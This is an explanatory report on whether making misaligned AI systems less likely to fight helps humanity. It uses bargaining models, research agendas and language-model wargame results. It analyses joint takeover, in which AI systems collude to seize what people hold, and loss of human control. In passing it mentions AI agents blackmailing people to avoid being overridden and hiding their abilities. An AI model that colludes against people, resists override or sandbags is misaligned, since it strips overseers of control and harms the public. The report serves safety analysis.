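# Is reducing conflict among misaligned AI systems good for humanity?

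## The question and the terms it needs

Conflict among AI systems is a topic in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most work in the field is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. A smaller literature covers the case where alignment fails for several powerful systems at once, so that their goals conflict with each other as well as with ours. Some researchers want to make such systems less likely to fight, while others worry that this would leave people worse off.

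In a simple case, two AI systems, A and B, each run large operations for a different company. Each picked up goals in training that its company never intended, and each could pursue them better with more computing power. Both claim the same data centres. People still run governments, the courts, the power grid and most of industry. A and B can fight over the data centres, through sabotage, cyberattacks or something worse, or they can agree to divide them. Should people want A and B to settle?

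Whether reducing conflict among misaligned AI systems is good for humanity depends on what the systems agree to do. Two such systems, A and B, might split the data centres between them and leave everything else alone, which would spare the hospitals and power lines that a fight would have damaged. Or they might realise while negotiating that together they could take the power grid too.

### Misalignment, conflict and third parties

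A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) compares the problem to delegation among humans, where the person who does the work and the person who benefits from it want different things. An AI system's goals can likewise differ from those of the people it works for, because people find it hard to state their goals completely and because the system inherits goals from several sources, some of which contradict each other. AI agents have already blackmailed people to override them, and have hidden their real abilities to avoid a task. A system can be misaligned without malice towards humanity, and two misaligned systems may have goals that are far apart or nearly the same.

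Conflict has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is an outcome that every party to a dispute would have given up for some available agreement. The main examples are war and threats that are carried out. Hard bargaining that ends in a deal is not conflict, and neither is lasting rivalry in which nobody wastes anything by fighting. A threat that works is not conflict either, however bad the result for the victim, because the victim gives in and the threatened harm never happens. If A and B each want the other to suffer, there may be no agreement that both prefer to fighting. Their war would then fall outside the definition, although it does just as much damage.

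Conflict reduction is any change that makes AI systems less likely to conflict with one another. Some changes alter what the systems want, for instance by training away spite, which means valuing another agent's loss for its own sake. Others alter what the systems can agree on, for instance by letting each one check that the other will keep an agreement.

A third party is someone affected by a dispute or bargain who is not one of its main parties. Between A and B, humanity is the third party, even if people built both systems and own the data centres.

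### Efficient for whom?

Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient for a group when no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. War is usually not Pareto-efficient. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, shows why with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One would win a war with probability *p*, and both would lose *c* by fighting. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the other. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. Each then has the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war but avoids losing *c*.

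Suppose the two sides are AI systems, A and B, instead of countries. The data centres are worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each system would lose 15 by fighting. War then has an expected value of 45 for A and 25 for B, while dividing the data centres in proportion to their chances of winning would give them 60 and 40. Suppose also that people hold other assets worth 50, of which a war would destroy 30. If A and B acted together, they could seize these assets without loss and would divide them in the same proportion. The numbers are invented to illustrate the problem.

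| Outcome | A | B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over the data centres | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Settlement that divides only the data centres | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Settlement that also takes what people hold | 90 | 60 | 0 |

If the group is only A and B, the last row is the only efficient one, because both do better there than in any other row. If the group also includes people, the last row is still efficient, but so is the row above it, because moving from either row to the other makes someone worse off. War is inefficient whether or not people are included, but people prefer it to the agreement that A and B like best.

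The table also gives a rough test for when people should want peace between A and B. Let *q* be the chance that a peace leaves people's holdings alone. Peace is then worth 50*q* to people on average, against 20 for war, so they should want peace when *q* is above 0.4. More generally, let *W* be what people get from war, *S* what they get from the settlement that spares them, and *T* what they get from the one that does not. If *S* is the best of the three for people and *W* is better than *T*, the threshold for *q* is (*W* − *T*)/(*S* − *T*). If war would leave people no better off than the worst settlement, the threshold is zero, and any peace is at least as good for them as war. Much of the disagreement over conflict reduction is about these quantities. The table leaves out an important possibility, that A and B neither fight nor combine but go on competing.

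*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) builds the same gap into a formal model. Each person hands all decisions to one AI agent, and every combination of the agents' actions has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the people. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but if both cars pick the same route, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they coordinated and took one road each, their average score would rise to 4. The passengers don't necessarily gain from this, because someone who wanted the sea view gets little out of the improvement if their car takes the motorway.

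Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when an agent acts against its own person's wishes, and a cooperation problem when the agents work badly together. They define their measures so that fully capable agents reach the highest total welfare for agents. To guarantee the same for people, they also require that each agent share its person's preferences, a condition that misaligned systems fail by definition. Cooperation among AI systems still matters, because they also prove that agents which serve their own people perfectly can, by failing to cooperate, leave those people arbitrarily far below the best they could have had. The model is more favourable to people than the case of A and B in one respect, since everyone in the model has an agent, while nobody bargains for people in the dispute over the data centres.

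### The case for peace and the case for rivalry

Those who favour conflict reduction start with the harm to bystanders. A war between very capable systems could destroy what people need to live, even if neither side meant to hurt them. Threats may be worse. A system that wants a concession from its rival has reason to threaten whatever the rival cares about, and it may carry out the threat if the rival refuses. At the extreme this is an s-risk, a risk of suffering far greater than any in history. These harms can occur whether or not alignment succeeds, so preventing them has value even if alignment fails. Removing spite from a system may also be easier than giving it human values.

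Those who favour rivalry argue that it gives people time. While A and B distrust each other, each has a motive to expose the other's plans and compete for human help, and each must hold back strength that it might otherwise use against people. Peace could end these advantages, and the abilities that let two systems avoid a war, such as checking promises and dividing gains, are ones they would also need for a joint takeover, in which AI systems cooperate to take control from people and share the proceeds. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, rejects the hope of playing misaligned systems off against each other, on the ground that people would never be included in the negotiations. If the systems would combine against people anyway, then rivalry protects nobody, and work on keeping the peace adds little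 to the danger.

The forum post *Should AIs be encouraged to cooperate* leans towards more cooperation but calls for a deeper analysis than it offers. It proposes training AI systems to negotiate, so that a leading system that fears its competitors does not destroy them first, along with most of humanity. It nonetheless rates gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence aided by subtle deception, as a bigger risk than wars of conquest.

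### Both dangers in the research literature

Research agendas began to address the subject in 2020. In January, Clifton published one for the Center on Long-Term Risk that focused on preventing failures of cooperation. In June, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), discussed both the danger of war and the danger of combination.

In discussing how researchers might detect what kind of relationship two AI systems have, Critch and Krueger first imagine a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth unfit for human life. The warring systems produce this result together, so no single system need have been built to cause it. Possible remedies include "peacekeeping" AI systems that detect violence and enforce a truce, and warnings that would let developers recall their systems. They then consider the opposite case, in which an unexpected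 coalition of AI systems brings "a runaway loss of power for humanity". They think powerful systems might keep one another in check for the safety of people if the relationships between them proved manageable. If those relationships proved too complex to arrange safely, researchers could advise building only one very powerful system, or none.

ARCHES explicitly makes no forecast and does not say which danger is more likely. It does warn that methods for AI systems to coordinate with each other could push people out of economic life unless someone also develops matching methods for AI systems to coordinate with humans. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that protocols that allow a human to be one of the coordinating parties may be considerably safer in the long run than protocols that exclude humans. In terms of A and B, such protocols would raise *q*.

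Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, turn the two dangers into separate categories. Conflict, for them, is any outcome short of Pareto efficiency among agents whose interests partly overlap, which takes in the exhaustion of a shared resource as well as war. Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that people do not want. (Their remaining category, miscoordination, covers agents that share a goal and still get in each other's way.)

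Both failures already occur on a small scale. For conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is more useful as an example of this type of failure than as a measure of current systems. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In markets with two sellers, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent as the sellers stopped undercutting each other and drivers paid more.

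Hammond and colleagues expect greater general capabilities to help AI systems avoid miscoordination, but warn that they may worsen both conflict and collusion, because those problems stem from the agents' goals. The categories can also overlap in a single event. When A and B agree to seize what people hold, they end their conflict and start colluding, and a measure that counts only wars avoided would score the agreement as a success.

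### Who is in control

What people stand to lose from a pact between AI systems depends on how much power people still have when the systems make it. People are in control as long as they can shut down, retrain or replace any AI system, even if doing so is expensive. Control is contested when an AI system, or several acting together, has a real chance of taking over and people have a real chance of stopping it. Control is lost when no group of people could reverse what the AI systems are doing.

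The last of these follows Critch and Krueger's idea of "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that transforms the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even if everyone agreed to try. This definition is stricter than some current usage. In its account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, a situation that might still be reversible with some sacrifice. An unstoppable AI also need not be fatal. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment, and they allow that people might keep some ability to steer a prepotent system they could no longer stop.

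While people are in control, they can stop a fight, and they can break up an agreement like the one in the last row of the table if they find out about it. Once control is contested, every row is possible, and the value of *q* matters most. After control is lost, a pact can take little more from people, so the argument for rivalry becomes much weaker. The argument about war and threats remains as strong as before, as long as there is anyone left to harm.

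*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect rivalry among AI systems to lose its value to people over time. In its model, several AI systems bid to partner with humanity, and people can receive the whole value of their cooperation as a result. That value shrinks to zero as the AI systems stop depending on people, however many bidders there are. This is a result about a model, and it does not show when such dependence would end.

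People might not notice when one stage gives way to the next. Critch and Krueger describe systems that become prepotent only after deployment, to their developers' surprise, and selection processes that favour systems whose behaviour hides their capabilities. This is a problem for any plan to encourage rivalry among AI systems early and peace later. The balance can also shift without any change in the AI systems, if a war among humans destroys the resources and coordination that people relied on to control them.

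## Why misaligned AI systems might fight, and what would make them stop

A and B would both do better by dividing the data centres than by fighting over them, so it is puzzling that rational parties ever go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war don't show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred. These include the explanations that no higher authority forbids states to use force and that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon was writing about states, but his model requires only two parties with opposed interests and the means to fight, and researchers on AI conflict have built on it.

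### The bargaining range

Let the prize be worth 1 and let *x* be A's share, so B gets 1 − *x*. As before, A wins a war with probability *p* and each side loses *c* by fighting, so war is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. (Fearon lets the two losses differ.) A prefers a division to war if *x* is above *p* − *c*, and B does if *x* is below *p* + *c*. The values of *x* between these limits, which both sides prefer to war, form the bargaining range.

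Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that each side would waste 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range, 0.2, is the total the two would waste by fighting. Harm to bystanders doesn't affect its width, so if A and B would waste little, the range is narrow even if the war would ruin everyone else.

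The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, even if A and B estimate it differently, and that neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average value for certain. It also assumes that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely a serious obstacle, since parties can pay each other or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Computing power is also easier to divide than something like a throne.

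### Private information

Now suppose A has found a flaw in B's defences and expects to win with probability 0.85. War is worth 0.75 to A, so A demands at least that much. B does not know about the flaw, still puts A's chance at 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.7. No share is acceptable to both. Given what each side would lose by fighting, the range vanishes whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.2 above B's estimate.

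A could tell B about the flaw, but B would then repair it. Fearon finds the same problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and conceded little, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces than Russia had about the Japanese. But Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

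A and B can also fight when they agree on who would win. Suppose A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and must make a single demand that B can accept or fight over. If A knew that the cost was 0.1, it would demand 0.7 and B would accept. Without that knowledge, A could be sure of avoiding war by demanding 0.6, but it does best on average by demanding 0.65. B then fights whenever its cost is below 0.05, which happens a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate Fearon's trade-off between a larger share and a higher risk of war.

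B cannot remove this risk by telling A how much fighting would harm it. B would give whatever figure made A demand least, true or not, so A would learn nothing. In Fearon's model, statements like this, which take no resources to make, do not change the chance of war. B can back its words with an action that does take resources, such as mobilising for war, but such signals can themselves make war more likely.

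### Shifting power

With full information, A and B might still fight if they could not rely on each other's promises. Suppose A is growing faster than B, so that its chance of winning a war will soon be well above 0.6. Once it is stronger, A can reopen any division they agree on today and demand more. A would gladly promise not to use its future strength, to avoid an attack now, but it will have no reason to keep its word later.

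Fearon models this by letting the two divide a prize of 1 again in every period, with each period worth δ times the one before. A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first period and then stays there. The most A can offer B at the start is the whole of the first period's prize. B attacks anyway if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is B's cost of war. Take δ = 0.9, which makes the whole stream of prizes worth 10, and let war cost B a tenth of that. A rise in A's chance from 0.6 to 0.68 is then enough to make B attack. B need not expect that A will ever attack it. It fights because of the peace it would have to accept later.

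A can remove B's motive by limiting its own growth or by handing over some sources of its strength, such as data centres. Disputes over data centres are harder to settle because whichever system gets more of them can use them to bargain for the rest. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because Stalin might have used them to press for more. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. A and B can transfer computing power in small amounts, so the problem may be easier for them than for states.

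A large advantage from striking first can also prevent any deal from holding. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking and 0.45 by waiting for B to attack, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, and B will concede no more than 0.55. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but one side would break any of them. The threat of retaliation does not help if the first strike would destroy the victim. Fearon doubts that states often face an advantage this large and thinks that smaller ones mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would keep. It is not known whether software attacks would give AI systems a larger advantage than states have.

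### Incompatible commitments and spite

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The second part of their series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, keeps Fearon's two main causes, private information and the inability to commit, and adds miscoordination and cases where parties do not find conflict costly on balance. Clifton considers this list complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases.

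Miscoordination can lead to war even when the bargaining range is wide. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 while B simultaneously binds itself to concede no more than 0.55. If only one of them had committed, the other would have done better to accept the demand than to fight, but the two commitments together make war certain. Being better able to make binding commitments does not solve this, because neither system knows in time what the other will commit to. Clifton suggests fallback rules, under which parties whose commitments clash bargain again instead of fighting.

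Preferences help determine how wide the bargaining range is. Clifton explains in words that spite narrows it. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, which adds spite to Fearon's model with equal costs of fighting for both sides.

Suppose each system subtracts *w* times the other's payoff from its own. A share *x* is then worth *x* − *w*(1 − *x*) to A, and war is worth (*p* − *c*) − *w*(1 − *p* − *c*). Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives the lowest share A will accept:

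*p* − *c*(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*)

The same steps for B give the highest share it will concede, *p* + *c*(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). The width of the range is the difference between the two, 2*c*(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). With *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, it shrinks quickly:

| Spite (*w*) | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width | Range vanishes if A puts its chance above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
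| 0.25 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 to 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.60 |

The last column assumes that B still puts A's chance of winning at 0.6. Without spite, a deal becomes impossible only if A is badly overconfident, but at *w* = 0.5 a modest error is enough. At *w* = 1, each system cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, so the equal costs of war cancel out. Above *w* = 1, both prefer war to every division, so their war would fall outside the definition of conflict.

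If only A is spiteful, the width is 2*c*/(1 + *w*), which is still 0.1 at *w* = 1. Removing spite from one system would therefore do some good even if the other stayed spiteful. A taste for risk also narrows the range. So does what Clifton calls unforgivingness, a preference for punishing the other side indefinitely over accepting less than one's preferred settlement.

### When work on conflict makes a difference

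Clifton and colleagues give two conditions for technical work on conflict to matter. First, capable AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict by themselves, either because they are unable to or because they do not expect to lose much from conflict. Second, alignment must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. It is insufficient if systems that try to do what their overseers want could still end up in a war that no overseer would endorse, for instance after locking in a rash commitment. It is unnecessary if people can make a system less prone to conflict even after failing to align it.

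Only the last possibility applies to A and B, which are already misaligned. Clifton and colleagues concede that it is hard to steer a misaligned system's behaviour. They are more hopeful about coarse changes, such as avoiding training that rewards spite, if developers make them before the system learns to behave well only because it is in training. They think this may be worth doing even if misalignment leads to an irreversible catastrophe, because some outcomes are worse than extinction.

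Clifton and colleagues mention that better cooperation might help AI systems collude at people's expense, but leave the analysis of that danger to others.

### Would advanced AI systems cooperate anyway?

The first condition fails if AI systems become so good at cooperating that they avoid damaging conflict without help. Allan Dafoe, who works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind and helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he questioned the hypothesis, which he described as the idea that skill at cooperation will grow with general ability until AGIs can solve even global coordination problems.

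If this hypothesis is true, conflict reduction has little effect, good or bad. In the earlier example, people get 20 from a war between A and B and an average of 50*q* from a peace, where *q* is the chance that the peace spares their holdings. Work that raises the chance of peace by *r* is therefore worth *r*(50*q* − 20) to people. If A and B would have settled anyway, *r* is close to zero. The work would prevent hardly any wars, and any pacts against people that it might have made possible would happen without it. Work to reduce spite could still matter, because even skilled bargainers can't find a deal when both sides prefer war to every division.

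The case for the hypothesis rests on things software can do that people cannot. Clifton notes that AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Carl Shulman has a related idea, which Dafoe finds especially compelling, that two AI systems could jointly build a third, check that neither has secretly biased it, and hand decisions over to it.

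Game theorists have studied an idealised version of mutual inspection called an open-source game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that each player in such a game submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

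*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this approach to private information. One party discloses what it knows only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. A could then reveal the flaw in B's defences after B had agreed to a settlement that took the flaw into account. Clifton reports that an efficient equilibrium always exists when parties can disclose and commit in this way.

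Real programs have been much less reliable. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 tournament could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Even when inspection works, it can do damage. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that being able to simulate another agent can lower total welfare by making new threats possible.

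Dafoe doubts that bargaining AI systems would let each other inspect their internal workings. People can guess at one another's motives because they share a biology and much of their culture, whereas AI systems may have goals that are alien to each other. Inspection might also miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes how a system behaves. A system that inspects a copy of its rival must also establish that the copy is genuine. Dafoe adds that an AI system might value each additional unit of wealth equally, and so accept all-or-nothing bets that most people would refuse. In Fearon's model that alone would not cause a war, because a risk-neutral party still has a bargaining range, although it is narrower than a cautious party's.

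Clifton expects the greatest difficulty early on. A system that spends time building a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind a rival that does not. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings. Some limits might be permanent. Simulations that use a lot of computing power might be the only way to learn how willing a very complex system is to fight, and a rival might still be unable to confirm that the system had disclosed everything.

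### What current models do

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all would gain by cooperating. When the models played a game only once, they all acted selfishly every time. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions, or let a mediator with a published plan act for them. Repeated play also increased cooperation, but much less when partners changed than when they stayed the same. Cooperation under these mechanisms rose in simulations that selected for the models that earned most.

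A competent selfish player defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the first result is not a sign of poor skill. The results with contracts suggest that current models can use commitment devices well once someone supplies and enforces them, but A and B would have to build their own.

Models attack each other readily when they have no such devices. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of models chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Of 80 games, 65 per cent ended in war, almost always in the first round. Adding a third player raised the share to 81.3 per cent, and telling two players that there would be exactly ten rounds led to war in every game. Letting two players exchange messages lowered the share to 42.5 per cent, even though the messages were not binding.

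Talk alone has no such effect in Fearon's bargaining model, so the AI models may trust words more than his rational parties would. Unlike those parties, the AI models had nothing to divide. Because Chupilkin gave them no way to strike a deal, the rates of war are weak evidence of how often A and B would fight. The effect of adding players or messages is more informative.

Differences in how much AI models cooperate seem to come more from each developer's training than from general ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games and found that they performed much alike in games of coordination and strategic depth. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time and Google's 8 to 57 per cent. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*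 (2026) found that in the last round of a repeated game, when a player can exploit its partner without consequences, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with generous partners and GPT 5.2 always defected against them.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some capable models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. By contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which language models were more inclined than humans to reach agreement, which made bargaining more efficient but possibly less equal.

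Most of these tests measure whether a model chooses to cooperate, whereas Dafoe's hypothesis is about the ability to find and secure deals that leave self-interested parties better off. The results are a reason not to expect capability alone to bring peace, but they are weak evidence about future systems that could inspect and rebuild one another. If those abilities arrive gradually, as the obstacles Clifton describes suggest, reducing conflict would matter most while AI systems can already do each other great damage but cannot yet verify each other's promises. People may still be contesting control at that stage, so a pact between AI systems could also harm them most then.

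### Two routes to fewer wars

One way to reduce conflict between A and B is to change what they want, by making them less spiteful or less willing to take risks, so that both prefer more of the possible agreements to war. The other is to improve what they can credibly agree on, through contracts, mediators, inspection, or fallback rules for when their commitments clash.

Contracts and reducing spite can't substitute for each other. Contracts can't prevent war between two systems that prefer it to any division of the prize. And even if neither A nor B felt any spite, B would still launch its preventive war against A as A grew, because B has no promise from A that it can rely on.

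Greater credibility would help A and B with a joint takeover as well as with a peace treaty, and Clifton warns that a partial improvement could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging systems to commit to threats more often. Reducing spite would make a joint takeover more attractive to A and B, though it wouldn't give them new abilities. If they seized something from people and split it evenly, each would value the result at (1 − *w*)/2 of what they took, which is a quarter at *w* = 0.5 and a half without spite.

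## How a war between AI systems would harm people

When A and B choose between a war and a deal, they give no weight to the blackouts, lost harvests and deaths that the war would cause for everyone else, unless one of them cares about people or needs them. Economists call such damage an externality, and parties tend to cause too much damage when it falls on others.

### Damage that neither side pays for

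In an earlier example, A did not know how much a war would damage B, demanded 0.65 of the prize, and so ran a one-in-four risk of war. Suppose people would lose *h* in that war, measured in the same units. A makes the same demand however large *h* is, because people's loss does not change A's payoff. If A had to compensate people in full, war would be worth 0.5 − *h* to A instead of 0.5, and its best demand would fall to 0.65 − *h*/2. Once *h* reached 0.1, a tenth of the prize, A would demand only 0.6, which B accepts however much a war would damage it, and the risk of war would disappear.

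The same gap affects how the two systems fight. Suppose A could raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65 by blacking out the region where B's servers are. This is worth 0.05 to A, so A does it even if people lose 0.2 from the blackout. B can do the same to A's region. If both do, A's chance of winning returns to 0.6 and people have lost 0.4.

While people are in control, they can shut down any AI system that does damage, which gives these systems a reason to avoid doing so. A system that relies on human workers is also worse off when those workers are harmed. Both restraints weaken as AI systems become more powerful and less dependent on people.

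A war between AI systems can harm only people who are alive and within reach of the fighting, so it cannot hurt anyone if a takeover has already killed everyone. People who have lost control but survive may be the most exposed, because they still need food and electricity and can no longer stop the war.

The more people would lose in a war, the riskier the peace they should accept. In the first table, where war left people with 20 of their 50, they should prefer peace if it had more than a 0.4 chance of sparing their holdings. If war would leave them with only 5, that chance would need to be above 0.1. If the war would be a skirmish that left them with 45, it would need to be above 0.9.

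### How the damage would reach people

A, B and people share power grids, communication networks and ports. An attack meant to cut off B's electricity can also cut off a hospital's, and blocking a shipment of chips may delay medicine at the same port. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to spread into energy management and transport, which would let a system do this damage from inside. For example, A could shut down a substation that its own copies operate instead of bombing it. People are safer where data centres have their own power supply, because an attacker can then hit the servers without touching the public grid.

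A and B do not need their own weapons if they can use the armed forces of the states that host them. The software company Palantir already offers a language-model tool for planning battles, as Hammond and colleagues describe. In Ukraine, human pilots still fly most drones remotely, but in March 2026 the country opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI meant to make drones and other weapons more autonomous. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since revised) reports this and notes that a drone that steers itself does not necessarily choose its own targets.

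An AI system could also start a war between states by giving bad advice. A might persuade its host's generals that B's host was about to attack, and human officers would then start the war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but warns that language models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which could lead some states to delegate the launch decision itself.

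In a war between two AI systems, A and B, A has a reason to harm people deliberately when they are useful to B. B's technicians, guards and paying customers all add to its strength, so A gains by killing or disabling them, just as it gains by destroying B's servers. B's dependence on these people also gives it a reason to protect them. Once B no longer needs people, both the reason to attack them and the reason to protect them disappear. Threatening people to extract a concession is a separate danger, covered in the next section.

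In a "flash war", fighting escalates faster than people can intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger to flash crashes in financial markets, where trading algorithms react to each other and prices collapse. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments hand command of their drone fleets to AI, and leaders who want to look tough write their red lines into the drones' software. One border violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone.

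Suppose that each side answers every attack with one that is 10 per cent larger. After 60 replies, the attacks are about 300 times as large as the first. This takes a minute if each reply takes a second, and two and a half days if a human officer needs an hour to approve each one. If each reply were 10 per cent smaller than the attack before it, the fighting would die out at any speed. Faster fighting therefore leaves people less time to change the rules for responding, which determine whether it escalates.

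Systems that could foresee this spiral would have good reason to avoid it, and they could negotiate as fast as they could fight. Hammond and colleagues think sufficiently robust AI might be better than human leaders at avoiding needless escalation, because it could take in more information and consider more outcomes. A flash war is therefore most likely between systems that are fast but shortsighted, or that have committed in advance to retaliating. Current models give some cause for concern. In Chupilkin's attack-or-wait games, about half of the two-player wars began with both sides attacking at once, and they came so early that an outsider would have had no time to step in.

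Some weapons could damage the biosphere. Critch and Krueger list nuclear winter and bioterrorism among the ways human activity could cause extinction this century. AI systems would be less exposed to either, since a data centre can keep running through a famine or an epidemic as long as it has power and spare parts. Fear of starving one's own population might therefore restrain A and B less than it restrains states. Nuclear explosions would still destroy data centres and factories, so a nuclear war would badly damage both systems. An engineered disease would not harm the machines, so it would weaken only a rival that depended on people. A system that could manage without human workers would be most tempted to use such a weapon against a rival that still needed them.

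### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has observed a war between powerful AI systems, so the closest evidence comes from wargames in which language models play national leaders or advise them. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). But peaceful moves were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

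Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

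All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for nonetheless describing GPT-5.2 as willing to choose all-out war. It also notes that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond to the accident. This is a fair objection to claims about what GPT-5.2 would choose, but it matters less for the harm to bystanders, because an accidental war would kill them too.

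GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. B would also face a deadline if A were growing so fast that B would soon be unable to resist it.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half on escalation, and collected roughly 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

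The gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises partly because the first figure is per decision and the second is per game. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, and an independent 2 per cent chance at each decision would produce nuclear use in nearly half of the games. The models in Payne's games also had to react to an opponent over many turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice. The models' advice to Jensen and colleagues was also unstable. When they asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

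*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the escalation may come from the goals the game assigns. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as in Payne's games, so they cannot say which difference mattered. If they are right about goals, this is bad news for bystanders, because a misaligned system that wants the data centres would resemble Red after it was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

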